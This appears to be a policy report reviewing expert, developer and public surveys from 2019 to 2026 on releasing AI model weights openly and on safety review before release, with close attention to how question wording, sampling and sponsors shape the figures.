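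The survey also used a statistical technique to find opinions that tend to go together. In one loose cluster, which explained only 5.5% of the variation in the survey, people who thought AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers also tended to think it unethical to release easily misused systems. This is consistent with the 2019 finding on AI safety and review, and is another hint that a panel of people who work on AGI risks will be more cautious about release than researchers in general.

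### Researcher surveys since 2024

A much larger survey from University College London (UCL) included a statement about openness. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv since 2020, and the survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, from 4.3% of those invited. The reported response rate of 7.6% is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey. About three quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

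In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked about the statement "Advanced AI models should be open-source" and report that most respondents wanted this. They did not define "open source" because the term is contested, and they warn that the answers depend on what it meant to each person.

The result does not necessarily conflict with GovAI's 2023 survey, though it looks like the reverse. In that survey, 84% agreed that labs should not open-source powerful models unless they can show that it is safe enough. A researcher could think that advanced models should generally be open and also accept an exception for models that nobody has shown to be safe. Respondents could express only the general preference through the UCL statement and only the exception through GovAI's.

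The topic of the surrounding questions may also have affected the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report the result alongside the finding that a majority also agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Respondents may have supported open source partly as a way to reduce a few companies' control over the field. That reason differs from wanting to reproduce an experiment, and it applies most strongly to the largest models.

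Still, when the team asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI, about 11% described malicious use and 10% other kinds of misuse, while 4% named the concentration of power. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world impacts. If more than half wanted advanced models to be open-source, at least one in six must have held both views. These views are compatible, but the team didn't ask how far developers should be responsible for what other people do with models the developers can no longer control.

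Openness was not a prominent part of the project. The team first published its results in March 2025, and the summary of that report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists thirteen main insights, none about open source. The results are also dated. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) cautioned even then that the fieldwork came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

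Other large surveys of researchers provide little evidence on this topic. A 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at major AI venues asked for forecasts, including the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but not for opinions on who should have access to models. Another survey grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how risky and how beneficial they thought AI was. O'Donovan and colleagues describe both surveys but mention no findings from either on open release.

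*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier AI companies in August and September 2025. Seventeen of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, out of public view. Their prediction doesn't show that they approved. If they are right, a question about open or closed models will miss part of the issue, because the public may not get even hosted access to the strongest systems.

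### Why the 2019 answers don't carry over to today's weights

The 2019 survey found that 22% of researchers favoured always sharing trained models, but this figure is not a baseline for measuring change in later surveys because the 2019 question was about something different.

Zhang and colleagues asked about "aspects of research", and treated code, training data and trained models as things that other scientists need to replicate a study. In that setting, a trained model is mostly supporting evidence for a paper, whereas people download the weights that companies publish today mainly to use them or build on them. As Tse and colleagues acknowledge, weights alone don't let anyone repeat the training from start to finish, which also requires the training data and code. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) makes a similar observation about academic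 work, where much recent progress seems to come from large general-purpose models whose developers publish the weights but not always the rest. A researcher who cares a lot about replication could reasonably have insisted on sharing trained models in 2019 and be indifferent to a weights-only release now.

The possible harm has changed even more since 2019. The worry then was GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs. In 2026 GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, turned published security fixes into working attacks on a web browser. Respondents who chose "it must be shared every time" in 2019 were not being asked about a model like GLM-5.3.

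Published papers, like released weights, cannot be recalled, which is one reason some researchers wanted review before publication. But readers of a dangerous paper still need the skill, data and computing power to carry out its method, and releasing the weights removes nearly all of those requirements. Even the open letter in favour of open weights that Microsoft published in 2026 concedes that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2026) argues that current governance frameworks are not equipped for these risks, though it also credits open-weight models with enabling breakthrough research.

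The question on review is out of date for a similar reason. An hour's discussion among the authors was a lot to ask of a university group with a risky paper. For a company about to publish the weights of a frontier model, it would be a very small part of the testing that people now argue about. Support for such a discussion is weak evidence of support for that testing. Some people who saw review as a waste of academics' time might still want strict checks on a handful of large companies.

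Researchers' sharing habits have also changed since then. After rising for several years, the proportion of accepted papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five of the leading machine learning and computer vision conferences covered by *Position*. The proportion with public weights also fell, though less sharply. These declines may not reflect a change in researchers' opinions, because their employers may be telling them to share less. Zhang and colleagues warned that their results captured views at one moment while the field's norms were still changing.

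It is hard to guess whether researchers have become more or less cautious about releasing weights since 2019. They have reason to be more cautious because some models can attack software, and reason to be less cautious because a few companies are gaining power. The UCL answers suggest that by 2024 many researchers took the concern about companies seriously.

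## Other expert and developer surveys, 2023 to 2026

Nobody appears to have asked a comparable group of experts GovAI's 2023 question again. Several later surveys on related subjects asked whether a rule would reduce risk, what deserves funding, what will probably happen, or which models a company plans to use. In the closest one, from 2024, experts rated a requirement to release models in stages before open-sourcing them, but the survey doesn't show how many wanted the requirement.

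### Staged release as a condition for publishing weights

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked experts how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and discrimination. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. A fourth, Noemi Dreksler, had co-written the 2023 survey.

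Under one of the measures, "Deploying powerful models in stages", a developer would start with a few users and applications and widen access through an API as monitoring gave it more confidence in the model. It would have to go through this process before open-sourcing a model.

Respondents said how strongly they agreed that the measure "would effectively reduce" each of the four risks. They had to assume that the law required it, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw the companies. So someone who thinks such a law would be a mistake could still strongly agree that the measure would make a biological attack less likely. The authors themselves warn against reading agreement as support for adopting a measure.

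Staged deployment is not among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities. They chose these by how strongly experts agreed that a measure would work across the four risks, and by how often experts put it in their own ten best. Outside audits before deployment did well on both criteria, with 62% to 87% of experts agreeing that they would work, depending on the risk, and almost two thirds including them in their ten. Staged deployment must have done less well on at least one criterion, but this is weak evidence about views on open weights because the item covered both gradual API access and open-sourcing. A respondent may have liked one part and had no view on the other.

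The written comments suggest that some respondents overlooked the second part. Several objected that staged deployment would not apply to open-source models, although the description explicitly included them. Others made the more substantive objection that bad actors could wait for the full release.

An earlier version of the survey listed the two ideas as separate items. In June 2024, 15 people rated 37 measures before a workshop at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. One item was ordinary staged deployment. Another was that developers should publish a powerful model's weights only if no substantial harm had emerged during a long enough period of API access. The second item is fairly close to the exception in the 2023 statement.

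The paper's appendix seems to list the 37 measures from highest to lowest rated, since its first five are the ones the authors name as highest rated and its last five are the lowest. If so, ordinary staged deployment came sixth and the rule about weights came nineteenth, in the middle. With 15 raters, a couple of different answers could have moved either item several places. A middling score is also hard to interpret, because it could come from people who think open weights add little risk or from people who think open weights are so risky that a trial period on an API wouldn't help much.

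### Views on open weights that experts volunteered

Uuk and colleagues also asked what else a regulator could usefully require. Suggestions included banning open-access models above a certain level of risk or capability, forbidding the release of weights before an evaluation, and requiring a delay between training a model and releasing it. In a comment on information security, at least one respondent strongly opposed forcing open-source models to close.

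The paper doesn't report how many people made each suggestion, so the comments show that some experts held such views but not how common those views were. The comments filled about 120 pages, and the authors summarised them with some help from an AI model, whose output they checked.

Experts most often mentioned open weights as a problem for other measures. They doubted that developers could enforce bans on high-stakes uses, check customers' identities or restrict fine-tuning once a model was available for download. Some pointed out that people might restore dangerous knowledge that a developer had removed. These are practical objections to the measures, and someone who values open models could raise them and conclude that regulators should rely on different ones.

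In August 2024, 76 of the 303 invited experts completed the survey. Another 29 started it but didn't finish, and the authors excluded their answers. Only six respondents worked in industry. About one in nine of the industry experts invited completed it, compared with more than one in four of those from academia and nonprofits. Of the 57 respondents who agreed to be named, one listed a leading AI company (Google DeepMind). The authors acknowledge that the high share of academics and nonprofit staff could have tilted the results towards caution.

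### Surveys on what to fund and what to research

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked AI governance specialists about money. It went to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 responded. The researchers picked people they believed knew about "longtermist" AI governance, meaning work motivated by effects on the very long-run future. Open Philanthropy, the funder that also had two staff members among the named respondents in 2023, commissioned the survey.

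The survey asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which were more specific than reducing extreme AI risk but less specific than a particular project. Even for a goal that concerned open release, this question would differ from GovAI's. An expert might believe that labs should hold back dangerous weights and still think that a grant to persuade them would be wasted. Another might want to fund research on open release because they were undecided about it.

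The results have circulated less freely than GovAI's. Readers at first had to request access to a folder. Rethink Priorities later opened it to anyone with the link but kept a policy on how people could share the contents. One of the researchers has since said that the list may seem to have odd omissions because the survey predates ChatGPT.

Research priorities are another indirect guide to experts' views on releasing weights. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranked areas of work on AI reliability and security by multiplying their importance by how much progress seemed possible. Forecasting what models will be able to do came first, and six of the top ten areas were about improving tests for dangerous capabilities. Better tests would help a developer decide whether to publish a model's weights, but people can want them whether or not they favor open release. Supporters of open release could use a reliable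 test to show that a model people now fear is safe to publish.

### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study on risks and responsibility with 272 experts, the largest recent panel. The study ran in late 2025 with funding from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can revise their answers.

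The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to something less measurable, such as democracy. They first assumed no new efforts to reduce AI risk, then assumed "pragmatic" efforts. Each expert gave estimates only for risks within their expertise but could pick three top concerns from the full list.

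| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new efforts | With pragmatic efforts | Experts who put it in their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |

Opponents of releasing weights usually cite the first two risks, and supporters often cite the third. The panel took all three seriously, but its estimates can't show whether its members would accept more danger from weapons in exchange for less concentrated power, which is roughly the tradeoff in open release.

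The fall in risk under pragmatic efforts is also hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues described these efforts only as practical and cost-effective, because they feared that more detail would steer the answers. They accept that experts may have imagined different policies. For example, one expert may have pictured limits on open weights, and another better testing followed by open release.

The panel also rated how responsible different groups should be for dealing with the risks. For nearly every risk, developers of general-purpose models and the governments and bodies that oversee them typically received 4 or 5 out of 5, while users received moderate ratings at most. This is in tension with open release, which gives users control that the developer would otherwise keep. But a developer could also try to meet its responsibility by testing a model thoroughly and removing dangerous material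 before publishing it. The paper discusses the security of model weights in terms of preventing theft, and a company that protects its weights from theft can still choose to publish them later.

A smaller study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, addressed closed weights through forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

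The experts then considered two sets of rules. The first would require frontier models to be proprietary, with closed weights, and to have safeguards against "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. The second would have major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that with both in place, the forecast risk fell back close to its original level.

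This is more direct evidence on closed weights than most expert surveys offer, because it links them to a specific harm. But it doesn't isolate their effect, since the first set of rules combined closed weights with better safeguards, and the return to near the baseline also depended on screening DNA orders. Respondents were also predicting risk, not recommending a policy. A biologist might expect closed weights to make an epidemic less likely and still think that the loss to research outweighs this benefit, or that screening orders would provide most of it with fewer drawbacks.

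The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) sets out to record their beliefs about AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the fourth wave, which covered the automation of AI research, company valuations, hiring and data centres. Forecasts like these can inform the debate over open weights. For example, if experts expected open models to catch up with closed ones, a rule that bound only a few companies would look less useful. Experts who agreed on that forecast could still disagree about whether the outcome would be good.

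At least one poll asked AI experts whether "we" should ban future open-source models that can be used to create weapons of mass destruction. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) mentions this poll, from the website YouCongress, and describes the experts as split, but doesn't say how many answered. The split is surprising at first, since the question assumes the models are dangerous. Perhaps some respondents objected to any ban, or thought that "can be used" would cover any model that helps a little with chemistry. The poll is weak evidence without a count, but it does suggest that there may be less agreement on holding back dangerous models when the question is about law.

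Meetings of experts sometimes suggest more agreement. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), written after a meeting organised by the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that the conflict between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps was receding. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) records another meeting, in which more than 45 experts and practitioners worked on approaches to safety that embody openness. The organisers of such meetings choose the guests and the theme, and people drafting a joint text tend to look for points they share. The results are useful for finding possible compromises but are weak evidence of how opinion divides in the field.

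The most serious gap is in China, whose companies publish the strongest open-weight models. There seems to be no published survey of what Chinese AI experts think about releasing them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. That survey covered what companies do, so it doesn't show what their researchers think. A researcher at one of the other ten might well want more testing than their employer does, or might think the company tests enough but doesn't publish the results.

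### Developers and companies that use open models

Surveys of people who build products with AI tend to show more enthusiasm for openness. For *Open source technology in the age of AI*, McKinsey worked with the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation to survey more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries. According to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, 76% of respondents expected their organisations to use more open-source AI over the next several years.

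Mozilla has an interest in the result, although that doesn't make the figure wrong. A larger problem is that respondents were predicting their own employers' use of a broad class of tools. McKinsey's examples range from Meta's Llama models to the Allen Institute's OLMo, whose developers publish the training data as well as the weights. A bank that plans to sort customer emails with a small open model would count towards the 76%, even if its managers opposed publishing a model that can attack a web browser.

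Buyers' priorities point the same way. In its own report on open-source AI, Mozilla found that 31% prioritised licensing terms and 26% ownership, and interpreted this as a shift towards control and flexibility over raw capability. Such buyers may prefer a capable year-old model with a generous licence to the newest model with a restrictive one. Many of them could probably accept a rule that delayed only the strongest models, but would lose much more from a rule against all open weights.

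Programmers' attitudes to proprietary technology are also only loosely connected to release policy. *Open source AI* (2025), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, compared attitudes by age. Respondents aged 35 to 54 were more negative than the whole sample about using proprietary technology at work or school, while those aged 20 to 34 were more positive about AI chatbots. Someone can dislike proprietary software because it is expensive or hard to modify without having a settled opinion on whether every AI company should publish its best model.

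These surveys still belong in the debate because they are evidence of the benefits of openness. If three quarters of organisations expect to rely more on open models, restrictions that covered ordinary models would burden many of them. But the surveys did not ask respondents to weigh those benefits against the danger from the most capable models. Companies that use open models can judge well whether the models save them money, but most have no special knowledge of whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

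### Why there is no trend since 2023

Uuk and colleagues came closest to repeating GovAI's question. Their long list of measures from the literature includes the 2023 statement word for word, but they did not ask respondents about it. The Rethink Priorities team said it might run a follow-up to its own survey.

The surveys don't establish a trend towards openness, because the groups and the questions were different. Most of GovAI's experts backed a limit on open-sourcing in 2023, most of the UCL researchers favoured open source in 2024, and by 2025 the experts in the YouCongress poll were split on a ban. The same people could have given all three sets of answers without changing their views.

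At least eight of the people named as respondents by Uuk and colleagues are also among the 2026 Delphi study's contributing authors, many of whom served on its panel. This overlap doesn't help much in comparing the two studies, because one asked what would reduce risk and the other asked how large the risks were.

The survey would not be difficult to repeat properly. Schuett and colleagues published their statements and described how they chose their experts, so another team could send the same statement to a group chosen in the same way, or even to the 33 people who agreed to be named. The team could not trace how any individual's view had changed, because the original answers were anonymous. It would also need to specify which models the statement covers, because an expert whose views on risk hadn't changed might still answer differently about today's models.

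## What the public says about open release and review before release

In polls that asked Americans directly about open-sourcing powerful AI models, opponents outnumbered supporters. In September 2023, 47% of voters were against it and 23% were in favour. In a later poll, probably from 2024, 56% were against and 15% were in favour. Required testing, review or safety standards seem to be more popular, with support between 59% and 86% in polls from 2025 and 2026.

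The evidence on review is also stronger than the evidence on open-sourcing, because pollsters with different interests have found large majorities in favor of review. Both results on open-sourcing come from one think tank that campaigns for regulation, and about three in ten of its respondents took no side. All these polls covered only Americans.

### Polls that asked about open-sourcing directly

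In the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, opponents of open-sourcing powerful models outnumbered supporters by two to one, and 30% gave neither answer. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters online for the institute from September 2 to 6, 2023, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. Open-sourcing a model usually means publishing its weights, but the institute left the word "weights" out of the question because it thought most people wouldn't know it, and accepted a slight loss of precision.

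The second poll, the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, reached 1,053 people through web panels on May 3. The published tables don't give the year, but it was probably 2024, because the institute had run only two polls by September 2023 and it weighted this sample to match the 2020 election result.

Respondents first read that open source models are ones "where the code is public, so anyone can use and alter them". They then read an argument from each side. Supporters argue that public access spreads the power and benefits of AI widely, instead of leaving a few organisations in control. Opponents argue that the models are becoming dangerous, that bad actors could use them to build biological weapons or spread propaganda, and that powerful models need to be controlled. The question was "Should we open source powerful AI models?"

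| Answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 15% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| No | 56% | 48% | 48% | 74% |
| Don't know | 29% | 27% | 37% | 21% |

Opponents outnumbered supporters in every party, but what they opposed is less clear. The question offered no middle answer, such as publishing models that pass a safety test. Some of the 56% might have accepted an exception like the one in GovAI's 2023 statement for experts. The question also doesn't define "we", so one person who answered "no" may have wanted a legal ban, while another may have wanted only for companies to be careful.

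Opposition was nine points higher than in September 2023. The difference is larger than sampling error would usually produce, but it isn't good evidence that opinion changed, because the two samples came from different sources and the 2023 press release doesn't include the full question.

The 26-point gap between Republicans and Democrats is also a rough estimate. Heavy weighting raises the margin of error for the whole sample to 4.9 points, about what a simple random sample of 400 people would have. The tables don't give the number of people in each party. If the parties were about equal in size, the gap is too large to be chance alone, but the true gap could easily be ten points smaller or larger.

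Republicans in this sample were also unusually wary of AI in general. 76% of them thought it would be good to stop or significantly slow AI progress, compared with 43% of Democrats. The institute's late June 2024 poll found no such divide on a related question. TIME reported that, rather than moving as fast as possible, 75% of voters in each party preferred a careful approach that would prevent the release of tools terrorists or foreign adversaries could use. So the party gap on open-sourcing may partly reflect who happened to be in the May sample.

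In July 2024 the institute polled voters on an argument by JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, that open source is a solution to political bias in AI. Robertson (2024) reports in *What voters want on AI from Trump* that 31% of Trump voters agreed. Robertson doesn't say how many disagreed and how many were unsure, so the rest weren't necessarily opposed.

In another question in that poll, respondents chose between more secure models that protect against Chinese competition and less secure ones that might protect free speech. The first option won by 43 points. Robertson takes this as a sign that few people share the free-speech case for open-source AI. But the wording tied free speech to lower security, a trade-off many supporters of open weights would dispute. It also brought in competition with China, so the result is weak evidence of views on open release alone.

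None of the 35 questions in the institute's June 2026 questionnaire is about open-source or open-weight models, so the direct results come from a time when the best open models were far weaker than today's. Since then, hearing about AI systems breaking into computers may have made some people more opposed to open release, while growing suspicion of the big AI companies may have made others less opposed.

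### The institute's own position

The AI Policy Institute describes itself in *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* as a think tank that advocates oversight of AI to reduce catastrophic risks. It says the field lacks an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it will fill this role. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, calls it a "pro-caution advocacy organization".

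A sponsor with a strong view can still run a fair poll. The institute publishes its questions, and in the May poll it gave respondents an argument from each side, though the one about biological weapons was more vivid than the one about spreading benefits. Readers can compare its results on safety testing with those of pollsters who have no evident stake in AI policy. There is no comparable result from anyone else on open-sourcing, so it is hard to tell how much the institute's choices affected those figures.

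### Questions with implications for open weights

Some of the institute's other questions affect open weights in ways respondents may not have noticed. In the May poll, 64% wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries of the United States, and 13% did not. Publishing a model's weights makes them available in every country, so a strict export ban would rule out open release for any model it covered. Respondents got a hint of this from one argument against the ban, which was that it would be hard to enforce without threatening open source models.

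TIME reports that 63% supported an export ban in June 2024 and 14% opposed it. Results were similar in June 2026, when 64% supported restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with countries such as China and Russia and 16% opposed them, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

In the same 2026 poll, 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, and 6% disagreed. A developer can't guarantee one for downloaded weights, so requiring it would in effect keep the weights of the most powerful models private. Nobody told respondents this, and many were probably imagining an emergency stop in a data centre, so it is unclear how many would still agree if they knew.

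The institute also asked which goal of AI policy matters more. In the May poll, 66% chose keeping dangerous models out of the hands of bad actors, and 19% chose providing the benefits of AI to everyone. The result in September 2023 was almost the same, at 65% and 22%. This choice is close to the central tradeoff in open release, but the question is worded as if the models were known to be dangerous.

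Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar worry about misuse, with 52% of Americans more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% more concerned about AI agents doing so by themselves.

### Support for testing and review

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll has the most detailed questions on review before release. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels on June 10 and 11, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats, 339 Republicans and 305 independents.

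The table covers six of the questions. The last three columns give the share of each party that favoured testing or review.

| Question (shortened) | For | Against, or chose the alternative | Not sure | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests of advanced models for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% | 56% | 65% | 56% |
| A formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 15% | 64% | 66% | 65% |
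| Required government review, not voluntary | 65% | 22% | 14% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| More focus on safety review than on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% | 74% | 62% | 70% |
| A formal review before wide release, not light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% | 76% | 64% | 63% |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% | 72% | 72% | 69% |

For the first, second and last questions, respondents read an argument from each side before answering. The other three offered a choice between two approaches. The question about light-touch oversight compared safety review to regulators' checks on new drugs before they go on sale.

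The bill in the last row had the most support and the least opposition. It would make companies test their own models, whereas most of the other proposals would directly involve the government in testing or review. Some people who want testing may be reluctant to let federal officials do it, and the arguments against the first two proposals both included concerns about government control.

Government testing for national security risks was the only proposal that Republicans supported noticeably more than Democrats did. The question described work that the federal government was already doing, and Donald Trump was president at the time, so trust in the administration may have affected the answers. The nine-point gap could also be chance. Given the size of the subgroups and the precision lost to weighting, a gap between the parties must be about ten points before chance is unlikely to explain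 it, and only the two 12-point gaps in the table are that large.

None of these questions distinguishes between ways of releasing a model. A company that launches a new chatbot on its own website is also releasing an advanced model to the public, so a required review would apply to that launch. People who supported review may have been thinking mainly of such products, because those are the ones they use.

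The AI Policy Institute had also asked voters about certification, which is close to licensing. Its *New Poll* reports that more than three quarters preferred federal regulation, with mandatory safety measures and government help in certifying new models, to letting AI companies regulate themselves. Another 24% preferred less restrictive regulation.

### University and news polls

Other pollsters' results suggest that the majorities for safety rules don't depend on who is asking. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Because the question mentions this drawback, the support isn't just agreement with a proposal that seems to have none. However, the question is broader than the institute's questions, since it doesn't mention release.

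Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports a poll of 1,202 adults, conducted from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The university published the results the day after President Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments of their models. Most respondents had backed a requirement, which goes further than the agreement. Voters in the institute's June poll also preferred required review to voluntary review, by about three to one.

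The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gave its respondents much more information. Its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the questionnaire and results from 1,202 adults surveyed between July 30 and August 7, 2025. They came from opt-in panels, and the response rate was 7.9%.

Respondents considered a proposal to require tests of any new AI program that makes decisions with significant effects on people, such as who gets a loan or a job. The government or an approved third party would test the program for bias, privacy, security and compliance with regulations, and a program that failed could not go into general use. Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order, before giving their final view.

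In the end, 79% favoured testing and 20% opposed it. Between 77% and 84% found each argument for testing convincing, and between 59% and 69% also found each argument against it convincing. The most persuasive objection was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests. On a scale from 0 to 10, 70% rated the proposal above the midpoint and 15% called it "just tolerable", so some of the 79% must have been fairly lukewarm.

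This is strong evidence of support for testing, but the tests would apply to particular uses of AI, not to general-purpose models. Under such a rule, a developer could probably still publish a model's weights, while a bank that used the model to approve loans would have to get its own program tested. So someone could favour the rule without objecting to open release.

Two other surveys asked more generally about control and oversight. Caridi-Doyle, a researcher at RAND, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 adults and found very strong support for monitoring and oversight of the most powerful AI systems. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government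 to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation. Neither finding is specifically about release, but both make it less likely that the support for review comes from a few favourable questions.

### Proof of safety before companies build a model

Some questions apply the condition before a company builds a system at all. In the institute's June 2026 poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it, and 8% disagreed. This statement has much the same form as GovAI's on open-sourcing, since both prohibit an action unless companies can show they have dealt with the danger. But the public was judging a far more powerful kind of system, and the poll gave respondents no argument against the statement.

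The institute also described three policies and asked people to choose between two of them at a time. The first was no regulation of AI systems themselves, with users responsible for anything illegal. The second was guardrails, meaning mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models. The third was a ban on building anything more powerful than existing systems until research had proved it safe.

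Respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the choice was between the ban and guardrails, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose guardrails. At least some of the 63% seem to have chosen the ban because the only alternative was no regulation, so quoting that figure as support for a ban could mislead readers unless the 21% is quoted too.

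The views of the 56% who opposed open-sourcing powerful models are similarly uncertain, because they could only answer yes, no or don't know. Many of them might have preferred open release after a safety review if that had been an option.

When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of AI development, 47% of respondents chose slowing down, and 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. This suggests most people want more caution but not a complete halt, which fits the institute's results quite well.

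### Comparing review with limits on open release

More of the public supports review than opposes open release, but much of the gap comes from people who were unsure. In the institute's own polls, 65% preferred required review in 2026, while 47% and 56% opposed open-sourcing in the two earlier polls. About 30% took no side on open-sourcing in each of those earlier polls, compared with 12% to 18% who were unsure on the review questions in the table.

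Among people who took a side, 67% opposed open-sourcing in 2023 and 79% opposed it in the May poll. Among those who took a side on review in 2026, 75% preferred required review to voluntary review. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the polls are from different years and used different kinds of question. Still, they suggest that fewer people have a view on open release than on review, and that people with a view on open release are about as cautious as those with a view on review.

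This is plausible, because most people have some experience of products that need approval, such as medicines, but have never had a reason to think about downloading an AI model. An opinion formed while reading two short arguments may also be easier to change than one about drug-style testing. If a campaign explained that hospitals and small firms run open models on their own machines, some of the unsure group might support open release. A widely reported attack using an open-weight model could lead them to oppose it.

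A large majority's support for required review does not mean that most people support a rule against open-sourcing, because a developer could still publish the weights of a model that passes the review.

### Age, education and familiarity

The University of Maryland survey gives the fullest breakdown of support for testing, although it doesn't report how many people were in each group. Support rose with education, from 75% among people with a high school education or less to 93% among those with postgraduate degrees. Higher-income groups were generally more supportive too. Support was 69% among people aged 55 to 64 and 78% to 84% in every other age group. There is no obvious reason for this difference, so it may be due to chance.

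Republicans (84%) and Democrats (81%) supported testing at similar rates, while independents were less supportive, at 63%. Independents were also less likely to have read or heard "a lot" or "some" about recent developments in AI (53%, compared with 73% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats). Familiarity with AI might increase support for testing, but the survey's tables don't directly compare the views of well-informed and less-informed people. Independents may instead be less supportive because they trust government less.

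The breakdown by education can't be used to infer views on open release. Highly educated people might support testing more because they know more about the risks of AI, but they might also know more about how open weights help researchers.

### Polls from industry and supporters of openness

Supporters of open models seem to have surveyed developers and companies more than the general public. The research company SlashData surveyed developers for Mozilla and found that 79% used open models. Only 51% had put one into a finished product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. Cost and privacy were their top reasons for choosing a model. These figures show demand for open models but don't measure opinion on releasing the most powerful ones.

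TechNet (2025), a technology industry group, commissioned a survey of 1,978 registered voters in November 2025. It reports that 69% thought a single national standard for AI development was important so that start-ups could compete with bigger companies. The survey did not cover open release, although supporters of open weights make a similar argument about competition that pollsters could easily put to voters. A single national standard could permit open release or restrict it, and these voters may disagree about which they would want.

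## How the wording of the question shapes the answer

Supporters and opponents of open weights could both strongly agree with GovAI's 2023 statement on open-sourcing, because it doesn't specify how much proof of safety a lab needs or who should judge that proof. The 84% agreement therefore shows less about which models these experts would release than it seems to. In experiments on other subjects, small wording changes have moved answers by almost nothing in some cases and by more than 20 points in others. Most of those experiments used students or the general public, and some of the effects are probably weaker among experts.

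### Four phrases in the 2023 statement

Fifteen of the survey's 50 statements use the word "powerful", and in most of them its vagueness does little harm. If a lab assesses the risks of a model that turns out to be harmless, it has only wasted some time. The definition matters much more when a statement advises withholding a model. "Powerful" could mean close to the best models of the time, or able to do something dangerous, such as break into computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is far stronger than any model from early 2023 but weaker than today's best closed models. Respondents who judge a model by what it can do would probably count it as powerful, while those who compare it only with the frontier might not.

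Most of these respondents probably took "open-source" to mean published weights, but even that loose meaning doesn't specify when the weights are published. An expert might object to publishing them on launch day but be comfortable with it after a year of hosted access.

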